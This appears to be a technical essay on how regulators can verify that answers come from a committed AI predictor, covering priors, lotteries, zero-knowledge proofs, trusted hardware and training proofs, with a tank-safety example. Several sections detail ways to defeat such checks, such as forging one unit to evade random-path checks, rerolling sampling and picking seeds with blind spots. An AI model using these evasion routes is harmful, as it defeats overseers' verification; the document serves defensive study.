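Another remedy is to let chance decide after everyone has agreed on the rules. *Trap Me If You Can* (Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues, 2015) used lottery results to generate a curve. CryptoExperts first committed to the source code for turning a seed into a curve by publishing it on the project's website. The seed came from many later lottery draws, so nobody, including the team, could know in advance what curve the code would produce.

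Fixing the rule before drawing the seed matters more than the source of the randomness. Trying out different rules beforehand gains the author nothing, because nobody knows yet which result each will give. In *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, Johannes considered using the S&P 500 index on a future date as the seed, but worried that people might later suspect the author of having written the rule afterwards. A trustworthy timestamp on the rule answers that worry. He also thought critics could object to arbitrary choices in how the rule processes the seed. That objection seems weaker, since choices made before the draw can't favour anyone.

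Somebody might rig the draw itself. In the mailing-list discussion *Million Dollar Curve*, Bernstein pointed to an American lottery insider who had tampered with the computer that generated the winning numbers and won $14.3 million. He was caught largely because Iowa required winners to be identified in public. Combining several lotteries helps, but a cheat can still target the last ones, when he knows all the other results. If he can pick among 1,000 outcomes for the final draw, he again has 1,000 candidates to choose from. Maxwell (2016) agreed in the same thread that there were better schemes, and said his own would begin with a document, with a known hash, that rigidly defines how to use the random result.

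A lottery works for curves because one curve that meets the requirements is about as good as another. That isn't true of priors in general, but a lottery can choose among priors that the regulator already accepts. If the list contains Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 99), and the tank passes only under Beta(1, 99), it has a one in three chance of passing. The designer can no longer choose the prior herself, but if she writes the list, she can add 20 priors similar to Beta(1, 99) and raise the chance to over 90%. She could also abandon a draw she dislikes and announce another, so the regulator has to write the list, set the date, and accept the first result.

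Taking a tank out of service because of a lottery is somewhat odd, and using the lottery to draw only the random seeds would be easier to justify.

### Priors from rival parties

People who disagree about the answer can check one another's choice of prior. Suppose the operator supplies one prior and residents near the plant supply another. We leave out the batch with bad welds for now to keep the arithmetic simple. If the operator chooses Beta(1, 99), the result is 0.8%.

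The regulator could average the two answers, or average the two priors and then update on the data. These methods can produce very different estimates. In the averaged prior, each party's prior starts with half the weight, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the one that made the 20 clean records more probable. The operator's prior gave them a probability of 83%.

| Residents' prior | Probability it gave to 20 clean records | Residents' answer | Average of the two answers | Answer from the averaged prior |
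|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 4.8% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Beta(5, 95) | 39% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Beta(41, 1) | Practically zero | 66% | 33% | 0.8% |

Averaging the answers rewards exaggeration. The residents raise the estimate to 33% by supplying the absurd Beta(41, 1). If the regulator averages the priors instead, that exaggerated prior loses all its influence because the records contradict it. The residents then do much better with Beta(5, 95), a moderate claim that about one tank in twenty fails.

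This discipline works in only one direction here. The operator could exaggerate too, with Beta(1, 9999), which implies that one tank in ten thousand fails. Twenty clean records are too few to distinguish that rate from one in a hundred, so the operator loses nothing. When the residents supply Beta(5, 95), the operator's exaggeration lowers the estimate from 1.9% to 1.2%.

Neither side has a reason to choose a moderate prior when there are no relevant data. None of the records comes from the bad batch, so they provide no evidence about how likely this tank is to come from it. If the operator puts that chance at 10% and the residents put it at 50%, their answers are 3.75% and 15.4%, and both methods give 9.6%. The residents could have raised the estimate further by claiming 90%.

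Rival parties are probably more useful for supplying hypotheses than weights. The residents might know about the bad welds, and the operator has no reason to mention them. In the averaged prior, any hypothesis that one of two parties proposes keeps at least half the weight that party gave it. This follows from the same inequality that adds ln K to the PAC-Bayes bound. A party that thinks the hypothesis is nonsense loses at most one bit, which is about as much evidence as seven clean tank records provide for a 1% failure rate over a 10% one.

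The regulator also has to decide who counts as a party. If the operator can bring in its parent company and its trade association as separate parties, it gets three votes against the residents' one. The regulator can prevent this by giving each side a fixed share no matter how many priors it submits, provided everyone can tell which side a party is on.

### Drawing the questions after the commitment

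The designer gains less per question from her search if she doesn't know the questions in advance. When the regulator draws them at random from a large set after she commits, she can search only for a prior that helps on average. If the candidate priors' answers vary independently across m questions, the best of 1,000 candidates shifts the average log-odds by about 1.62/√m. For 500 tanks the shift is about 0.07, which would lower an estimate of 3.75% only to 3.5%.

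The independence assumption is false for tanks of the same type. They share one failure rate, so a prior that favours low rates lowers all 500 estimates together. The designer then gets the full shift of 1.62 on every tank, whichever ones the regulator draws. Asking random questions helps only if the same slant would hurt her client on some of them. The regulator could include, for instance, the chance that a rupture elsewhere has a cause other than tank failure, or the value of an insurance policy against ruptures, which the client would like to be high.

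A regulator has little choice about which real questions to ask, though it can choose practice questions freely. For example, a decision about the client's tank is due, and the client knew that before the designer started work.

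## Showing that an answer came from the committed predictor

A commitment doesn't stop the designer from answering with a different model. She can file the record of the tank predictor, which gives 3.75%, and then send the regulator an answer of 0.8% from a second predictor that leaves out the batch with bad welds. The regulator can catch this by working out the record's formula on a pocket calculator. Catching it is much harder when the predictor is a network with billions of weights that runs on the designer's computers and that she may want to keep secret.

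### Running the predictor again

Anyone who has the weights can run the network on the same question and compare the answers. The regulator then has to trust only its own computers, and the check takes about as much computation as the designer's first run. But the regulator needs the weights, so the designer must either publish them or hand them over in confidence.

Two honest runs of the same network on the same question can give different answers. Networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long addition depends on the order. Just above 2,048, for example, the standard 16-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s to each other first gives 2,050. Different chips split up long sums in different ways. Even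 on one chip, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, and so on how many other customers are online.

These differences are tiny, but they can grow when a network writes text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed token alters every later one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the team rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model,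 this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. A different type of chip could still add in a different order.

If the predictor's hypothesis generator writes its proposals as text, one changed token could decide whether it mentions the bad batch. An honest designer might report 3.8% while an honest regulator gets 0.8%. Tolerating small differences wouldn't resolve a gap that large, and it would let a dishonest designer change her answer slightly. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, she could report 2.05% as 1.95%, and the tank would pass.

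Solberg avoids the problem by converting the network to whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order, and by setting a fixed rule for every rounding step. This makes the network somewhat less accurate. The converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Two newer models, once converted, scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A designer who wants exact reruns should convert the network before committing and test the converted version, since it will produce the answers.

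Exact reruns also let a regulator settle disputes without running the whole network. Suppose the plant operator and the residents both run the committed predictor and report different answers. The regulator can ask each for its intermediate result halfway through, keep the half in which they first disagree, and repeat until only one step remains, which it can check itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The protocol works if at least one of the two parties is honest.

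### Looking for a substitute from outside

A regulator that can only ask a predictor questions can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both and test whether they come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations to the model. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by the weights Meta had released.

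Such tests work best against a provider who gives everyone a cheaper model. But the tank designer needs to cheat only once. If she uses the second predictor for one question in 1,000, a regulator who tests 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of including that question, and would still have to notice that its answer was odd. She can also answer honestly whenever she recognises a test.

With every answer, the server can send a fingerprint, which is a short digest of the network's internal values. Someone with the weights can then check the answer by recomputing the values and comparing them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. Ong and colleagues (2025) reported that their version, *TOPLOC*, detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. The check takes little computation, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure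 for Verifiable AI* that fingerprints give a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one. A forger might still be able to design internal values that pass.

### From committed weights to a checked proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the designer show that an answer came from the committed weights while keeping the weights secret. She first treats the list of weights as values of a polynomial, commits to that polynomial, and files the commitment with the rest of the record. Later she can prove the polynomial's value at any point a checker chooses.

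She also writes the predictor as an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. For functions that are awkward to build from these operations, she uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair she used is in it. When a question arrives, she runs the circuit, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that they are consistent with the circuit.

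The last step of the tank predictor can serve as a small circuit. It computes 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.83%, or in whole numbers

10 × 3,000 + 90 × 83 = 37,470,

which stands for 3.747%. The probabilities 10 and 90 are the values of w(x) = 10 + 80x at x = 0 and x = 1. The failure rates 3,000 and 83 are the values of f(x) = 3,000 − 2,917x at the same points. Suppose the designer has committed to w and f. She can then prove the total with a procedure called *sumcheck*:

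1. She sends the product of the two polynomials, g(x) = 30,000 + 210,830x − 233,360x².
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 37,470, the total she claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = −4,749,850.
4. She opens w(5) = 410 and f(5) = −11,585. Their product is also −4,749,850, so the checker accepts.

If she claims 8,300 instead, which stands for 0.83%, she has to send a different quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8,300. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. With a 31-bit prime, the checker picks one of about two billion numbers, so her false claim passes about once in a billion attempts. Real systems choose from much larger sets.

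For two products, this takes more work than computing the sum directly. But each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million products takes only 20 rounds. Most of a network's computation is sums of products. The checker starts from the answer and works back through the layers until the only claims left are about the question and the committed weights.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes two further steps that practical systems use. The designer replaces the checker's random choices with a hash of all earlier messages, so she can send the whole proof at once and anyone can check it later. She also adds random polynomials to mask the openings, because two unmasked openings of w would reveal both probabilities.

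A checker who accepts the proof has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that verifies the proof, but not the designer or her computers. The proof doesn't show how the weights were produced, so that needs separate evidence.

### What proofs cost

In July 2026, Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, an existing proof system, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds it took to produce the response. zkGPT also used 240 GB of memory.

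Xia and colleagues say proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these can take up far more space than the weights. Sanjaya and colleagues cut the time to 30.6 seconds by splitting the network into 12 parts and proving them in parallel, but that is still more than 300 times as long as the response took. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the designer can't change those values at the boundary.

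Shortening a question reduces proof time by a smaller proportion. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used another proof system on GPT-2, proofs took only about 1.8 times as long when the input increased from 4 to 32 tokens.

Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

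| System and source | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (Sanjaya and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 64 | 147.7 s | 2.3 | Yes |
| zkComposer (Sanjaya and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 64 | 30.6 s | 0.48 | Yes |
| zkLLM (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 s | 0.39 | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.023 | No |
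| FlashProve (Solberg) | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 0.009 | Yes |

The machines and security levels differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. But Sable's time per token is about a hundredth of zkGPT's, even though its model is more than 200 times as large. Solberg reports that proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

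Sable is faster partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, where it lets someone check an answer without loading or rerunning the model. Each proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one token of the answer, the most likely next one.

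A regulator judging a tank can easily wait 92 seconds. The delay matters more when Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, because the agent has to wait for each answer.

Companies don't yet sell such proofs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in September 2026, mostly from copies dated May, and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Its rating for the technique implies a wait of roughly five to ten years, because proofs for the largest models cost far too much. Sable's figures make that estimate look somewhat pessimistic for medium-sized models, though a research system with public code is still far from a service that customers can buy.

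### Checking random paths through the network

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method that checks only a small part of the calculation. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes its value from units in the layer below:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ are the values of the units below, wᵢⱼ are the weights on the connections, and φ is a fixed function. The server commits to all these values in a Merkle tree and sends the root with its answer. The checker then picks a random output unit, a random unit that feeds into it, and so on down to the input. For each unit on this path, the server opens its value, the values that feed into it and the committed weights. The checker recalculates the unit's value and rejects the answer if it doesn't match, within a tolerance for rounding.

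On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. Checking the random-path proof took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for the zkLLM proof. The random-path proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it reveals the weights and values along the path.

The formal guarantee covers only a server that runs a substantially different model and commits to the values that model produced. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with the base and chat versions of the same Llama model, whose weights are very similar. On 25 text sequences, the differences between the committed and recalculated values were always large enough to detect. None of their attempts to forge values that would match the original model's weights succeeded in about 3.5 million path checks on the chat model.

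A simple forgery can still go undetected. The designer runs the committed predictor honestly up to some wide layer, changes the value of one unit there, and correctly calculates everything after it from the altered value. Only that unit fails the check. If the layer has 4,096 units, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it, and the regulator would need at least 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching her. Whether changing one unit is enough to turn 3.75% into 0.8% depends on the network, but she can try every unit before choosing.

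Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave full protection for language models as an open problem. They suggest using the method where a provider answers many questions and would face a heavy penalty if caught cheating. It is therefore better suited to a company tempted to save money on every customer with a cheaper model than to the tank, where the designer has to cheat only once and her client may gain more than the penalty costs her.

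### Trusted hardware and a public log of software

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts in a protected area, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with one the provider has published.

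The best-known large deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, which processes requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records every production release of the server software in a public, append-only log and lets researchers inspect the software. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server is running software listed in the log and encrypts the request so that only such servers can read it. If Apple secretly installed an unlisted version on a server, devices should refuse to send requests to that server.

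Apple built this system to protect users' data, but a regulator could use the same design to identify a predictor. The regulator's computer would accept an answer only from a machine whose signed hash matched the committed record. The hash has to cover the weights and settings as well as the program. If it covers only a program that loads whatever weights are on the disk, the designer can swap the weights without changing the hash.

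On trusted hardware, the program runs at nearly full speed and the weights can stay secret, but the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, signing keys and tamper protection. In *ZK-SR117*, a study of proofs for bank supervisors, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) mention the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks, which broke the protections of Intel's SGX system. They think the supervisor should choose between faster hardware and proofs that need no trusted manufacturer.

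Customers of the large AI companies can't easily choose this option either. Ansari found that Google and Amazon rent out protected machines and that Nvidia documents the feature for its AI chips, but none of the four vendors offered it through the service customers use to query models. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, not missing technology, and expects it could take two to three years to close.

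### Sampling, withheld answers and wording

Even a perfect proof about the network can leave the designer free to change the result. In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, the answer also depends on how the system words the question, which explanations the generator draws, how it averages them, and whether it withholds the result. The proof or the signed hash has to cover all these steps.

The easiest way to cheat is to repeat the sampling and keep the preferred answer. The generator that makes 20 draws per question misses the bad batch in 82% of runs, so a designer who can run it twice has a 97% chance of getting an answer of about 0.8% at least once. Both runs use the committed weights, and she can attach a valid proof to either. Sable prevents this by calculating the random seed from a number the client supplies and including the sampling in the proof. For the tank, the regulator should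 supply the number, once per question, so that neither the designer nor the operator can try several. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling.

Withheld answers also need proofs. If the designer sends proofs only with the answers she releases, nobody can tell whether she withheld the others to follow the rule or to serve her client's interests. The regulator can number its questions and require either an answer to each or a proof that the committed rule required the system to withhold it. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the prediction, that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the threshold α. The designer can also hide information by cutting an answer short. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a shortened reply as a valid shorter one, while Sable also proves that the reply stopped where the rule required.

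A proof also applies only to the exact text that entered the circuit. Suppose the regulator asks about leaks and ruptures, but the designer's software shortens this to ruptures. The network correctly returns 3.75%, and the proof is valid, although the answer to the regulator's question was 6.0%. To prevent this, the regulator can hash its own question form and require the proof to start from that text, so that any rewriting happens inside the committed program. The same applies to extra statements in the context, such as "the tank passed its last inspection". Including these steps should add little computation compared with running the network.

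None of these methods shows that the predictor is fair. Proving fairness requires an agreed measure and data to apply it to. Uddin and colleagues, for example, proved the gap between two groups' approval rates under a mortgage-lending model, using 32,768 real applications and 32 proofs that took under four seconds each. A proof that the model had produced a particular decision would not have revealed that gap. Likewise, a designer who commits to Beta(1, 99) and leaves out the bad batch can attach a valid proof to her answer of 0.8%. The proof shows that the committed predictor gave the answer, but not that its prior was fair.

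## When the prior is learned from data

The tank designer wrote Beta(1, 99) in one line, so a reviewer can read it and ask where the numbers came from. A trained network has a *learned prior*, the assumptions built into it before it receives any records about a tank. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, and they depend on millions or billions of weights. The designer can still commit to the weights, but a reviewer who opens the commitment can't tell by reading them what tank failure rate the prior implies.

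### Where the prior is in a trained network

Many different settings of the weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and networks with these settings can disagree about a new case. The setting the designer ends up with depends on the data, the architecture, the training objective, the random seed and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of examples. It is hard to tell how much each contributes. According to *Shaping the Prior* (2026), the developers of TabPFN, a network for data in tables, changed its training data and architecture together in version 2, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the training data alone.

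A reviewer can learn about the prior by querying the network. Suppose it estimates the risk at 1% when it receives no records and at 0.83% when it receives 20 clean records. If its prior is a Beta distribution, a/(a + b) is 1% and a/(a + b + 20) is 0.83%, which gives Beta(1, 99). But this method is sensitive to small errors. If the second estimate were 0.80% or 0.87%, the prior would seem to carry the weight of 80 or 134 tanks instead of 100. The network's prior may also not be a Beta distribution, and the reviewer can't tell from these two estimates how the network treats tanks with bad welds.

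The word "prior" could refer to several parts of Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish. P₀ is the Bayesian prior, which, together with the data, defines the correct answer. The initialisation distribution describes the random weights with which training starts, and their safety theorem uses this distribution, not P₀, to count dangerous predictors. Q is the trained network. For the tank, the correct answer under P₀ might be 0.83%, while an untrained network might output 47% and the trained one 0.9%. The regulator receives the 0.9%, so the designer has to commit to the weights of Q as well as the formula for P₀.

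Bengio and colleagues do not start from a pretrained language model. When the labelled data don't adequately establish what a statement means, they want the predictor to be uncertain or give no answer. But they do suggest experiments that start from a language model, and a company might build its product that way to save money. Everything the language model had learned could then influence Q without appearing in P₀ or the dataset. The labelling step, for which they specify only requirements, could have a similar gap. If the designer uses a trained model to separate measurements from claims, the record should include that model's weights too.

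### Priors written as data generators

The most readable learned priors are those of *prior-fitted networks*. The designer writes a program that invents datasets, and trains a network to predict the entries it hides. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for this approach, notes that the program implicitly defines the prior. For the tank, the program could work like this:

1. Draw a failure rate from Beta(1, 99).
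2. Simulate 21 tanks with that failure rate.
3. Show the network what happened to 20 of them, and ask for the probability that the last one fails.
4. Penalise the network by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened.

The designer repeats this millions of times. Among the simulated cases in which the first 20 tanks survive, the last one fails 0.83% of the time. The average penalty is lowest if the network answers 0.83% in those cases, so that is what it learns to do. In general, training minimises

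L(w) = E[−log q_w(y | x, D)]

where w stands for the network's weights, D for the visible records, x for the new case and y for its outcome. The average runs over all the datasets the program can produce, and the lowest possible value belongs to the Bayesian answer under the program's prior. Once the network is ready, it reads real records as input and answers without further training. The entire prediction algorithm is in the weights, as *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) points out.

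If the designer changes step 1 to Beta(1, 1), the network learns to answer 4.5%. She can also change the answer less visibly by discarding some of the simulated datasets. Suppose she keeps Beta(1, 1) but discards any dataset with a failure rate above 4% as unrealistic. The network then learns to answer 1.7%, and the tank passes. Such filters are common for good reasons. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a family of networks for tables, reports discarding tables whose outcome nobody could predict from the other columns. Any such filter is part of the prior, so it belongs in the record.

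General-purpose networks need a more varied generator. Seldon's generator draws a random diagram of which variables influence which others, picks a random function for each link, and fills in a table row by row. One table might happen to resemble data on tanks whose age affects the thickness of their walls, which affects whether they fail. The generator also deletes cells from half of the tables, sometimes with a probability that depends on the deleted value. A network trained without such selective gaps would probably not account for the possibility that tank operators leave out failures.

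Even a hypothesis that the generator can produce may have almost no influence if it is rare. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained the network in *TabICLv2* on about 35 million synthetic datasets. If only one in a million had contained something like a batch with bad welds, the network would have trained on about 35 examples, probably too few to learn to recognise such a batch. TabPFN was trained on about 130 million datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026), so the same rate would have given it about 130 examples.

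### Which generators are public

*pretrain nanotabpfn*, a tutorial by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, describes the prior as "a random program" and includes the whole pipeline for a small teaching version. The tutorial doesn't make the company's main generator public. Prior Labs (2025) called TabPFN's training tables proprietary in slides for a talk, and Qu and colleagues report that they couldn't test TabPFN v2's prior in their own network because the prior isn't open-source.

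| Model | Can outsiders get the weights? | Can they get the generator? |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, first version | Yes | Yes |
| TabICLv2 | Yes | Yes, according to its developers |
| TabPFN v2 | Yes | No |
| Seldon-Mini and Seldon | Yes, under licence | No, only a description in prose |
| Seldon+ | No, only answers through an online service | No |

For a time, the TabICL project offered only the first version's generator, so a regulator should check that the available code is for the right version. A prose description is a poor substitute for the code. The description of Seldon's generator, for example, lists "linear, smooth and piecewise-constant functions" but not how often the program picks each kind, so two programs could both fit the description and produce networks that make different predictions about the tank.

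A public generator can still be a poor one. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares several networks for tables and concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and that results depend on how closely the training data resemble the task. Some developers therefore add real tables to the training data, which makes the prior harder to inspect because a program no longer defines all of it.

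Qu and colleagues developed their generator mostly without testing how each change affected the results. They explain that detailed tests would have been impractical and could have tailored the generator to the datasets they used for checking. A predictor's designer could likewise write the generator without looking at what it implies for any particular tank, but the regulator would have to rely on her word that she hadn't looked.

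### Fully open language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody designs its prior as a whole. The Allen Institute for AI comes closest to publishing one, by releasing the data, code and weights of its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the training settings for the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and the stages in which they received their data.

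The institute also releases checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during development. For most of these models, outsiders can download the network after general training on text, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. An auditor could ask all four versions about the tank. If the estimate fell from 4% to 1% after the preference training, the auditor would know to examine the preference data first.

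A checkpoint's files can change while its name stays the same, so *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which used many of these checkpoints, recorded a hash for each download. A designer who builds on an open model should do the same.

Even when the training data is published, the prior is hard to inspect. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 5,000 years to read a trillion tokens, and models of this kind train on several trillion. A program can search the data for every document about tank welds, but it can't show how much those documents changed the answer. Measuring that directly would require removing them and training again. According to *Olmo 3*, the larger model trains at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, so each trillion tokens would take a single chip about 16 years and cost roughly $425,000 at $3 an hour.

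### Using a closed model's answers as a prior

With a closed model, outsiders see only the answers. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, show how to build a prior from those. They ask the model the same kind of question many times and treat its varying answers as imaginary data. A parameter α determines how many real observations the AI's opinion is worth. They start from a Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions, which they centre on the AI's answers. For a simple yes-or-no outcome like the tank's, the result is

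estimate = (αp + k) / (α + n)

where p is the share of "fail" among the AI's answers, and k is the number of failures among n real records. Suppose the AI answers "fail" 5% of the time, and the 20 real tanks all survived.

| Weight of the AI's opinion (α) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tanks | 4.9% |
| 100 tanks | 4.2% |
| 10 tanks | 1.7% |

The tank passes only if the AI's opinion is given little weight. O'Hagan and Ročková suggest tuning α on held-out data, which makes sense for one of their examples, a dataset on six skin diseases. The tank has only 20 records, none of them failures, so there is little to tune α on. The designer therefore has to choose α and record it in advance, along with the exact questions put to the AI.

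O'Hagan and Ročková also assume that the AI's training data, which the user can't see, differ from the user's own data. If the AI had already been trained on the regulator's register, the 20 clean records would count twice. An auditor could search for the register in OLMo's training data, but not in a closed model's.

The designer can at least turn the AI's opinion into something she can commit to. She asks her question 1,000 times, files all the answers, and from then on uses only the file. If 50 of the answers are "fail" and α is 100, her prior is equivalent to 100 imaginary tanks, five of which failed. Anyone can read and criticise this prior, and it stays the same if the company changes its model. However, this works only for topics she can foresee, because a new kind of question would need new answers from the AI.

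### Committing to weights, data and training

The designer of a trained network can commit to the weights, to the training data and procedure, or to both. If she commits to both, she may be able to prove that the data and procedure produced the weights.

| What she provides | What it establishes | What she could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Identity: which network she has to use | Train it on anything |
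| Commitment to the data and training procedure | Origin: what she says the network came from | File one dataset and train on another |
| Proof of training | That the committed data and procedure produced the committed weights | Choose slanted data, or train many networks and keep one |

Without a proof, an auditor could retrain the network to check that the weights came from the data. For TabICLv2 this is affordable. Qu and colleagues report that training took 24.5 days on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost about $1,800 at $3 an hour. But the auditor would need to see the data, and rounding differences between machines could make the retrained weights differ slightly even if the original run was honest.

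A zero-knowledge *proof of training* avoids both problems. Melissaris and colleagues built one for XGBoost, a popular method that makes predictions from tabular data by combining many small decision trees. One tree might test whether a tank's wall is thinner than 8 mm and adjust the estimate, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The designer commits to the data and the trees, then proves that running XGBoost on that data produces those trees.

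The designer doesn't have to prove every step of the original search. The checking procedure recomputes the starting estimate from the overall share of failures, then runs every record through each finished tree and adds up the remaining errors at each branch. These sums are enough to confirm that no other question would have divided the records better and that each adjustment has the right size. XGBoost has to build the trees one after another, but the designer can prove many of them in parallel because they already exist.

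Melissaris and colleagues replaced XGBoost's rounded decimals with fixed-precision numbers, so that the proof has only one correct result to check. This changed accuracy by less than 1% on their test data, which covered breast cancer, credit default and forest types. Proof systems calculate modulo a large number, so values that get too large wrap around like the hours on a clock. A cheat could choose values that wrap around to make a false equation look true, so the system also proves that all values stay within range. A simpler version for random forests was three to six times as fast as the nearest earlier system.

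They also suggest combining the proof with other proofs about the data, for example that it came from approved sources. For the tank, the designer could prove that every record she used appears in the regulator's register and that she used as many records as the register contains for tanks of this type. She then couldn't leave out a 21st tank because it failed.

### What proofs cost for neural networks

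Proving the training of a neural network is much harder, because training consists of thousands or millions of steps that each change all the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, a modest image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

Their own system is far faster because it proves a model's score on test texts instead. An auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. Finally, the developer proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. The proof doesn't connect the weights to any training data, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training. A developer who had bought the weights from someone else could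 produce the same proof.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | A score of the finished model | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | A score of the finished model | 131 seconds |

The last two rows come from timing the main operations separately, so a complete proof might take longer. Checking takes less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens.

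Nobody seems to have proved the full training of a large language model. If proving took about 45 times as long as the computation itself, the larger OLMo model would need around 700 chip-years of proving per trillion training tokens, or almost $20 million at $3 per chip-hour. That ratio is in the range Solberg reported for answering questions with Sable, but training is more complicated than answering, so the real cost would probably be higher.

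### Biased data and hidden behaviour

A proof of training can't improve the data. If the designer trains on a generator that discards failure rates above 4%, she can prove that she ran it faithfully, and the network will still answer 1.7%. A proof also wouldn't correct the bias of a language model trained mostly on operators' brochures. The proof is useful because it lets a regulator know which data produced the network, so people can argue about the data instead of the weights.

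Testing the finished network can't fully replace that argument. Theoretical work, such as that of Bell and colleagues, shows that no efficient question-and-answer test can find every behaviour that somebody might plant in a model.

### Choosing among seeds

Even with honest data and a valid proof for each run, the designer can train several networks with different seeds and file the one whose answer she likes. The arithmetic is the same as for choosing among priors, except that each attempt costs more. Twenty full runs of TabICLv2 would cost about $35,000. She could save most of that by repeating only the last of its three training stages, which takes two of the 24.5 days, but networks that share the earlier stages probably differ less, so she would have less to choose from.

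Networks trained from different random seeds can score almost the same on a standard test and still behave very differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices in this final training stage. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Someone who wanted a network with a particular blind spot could have picked one from this collection, and the standard test score would not have exposed the blind spot.

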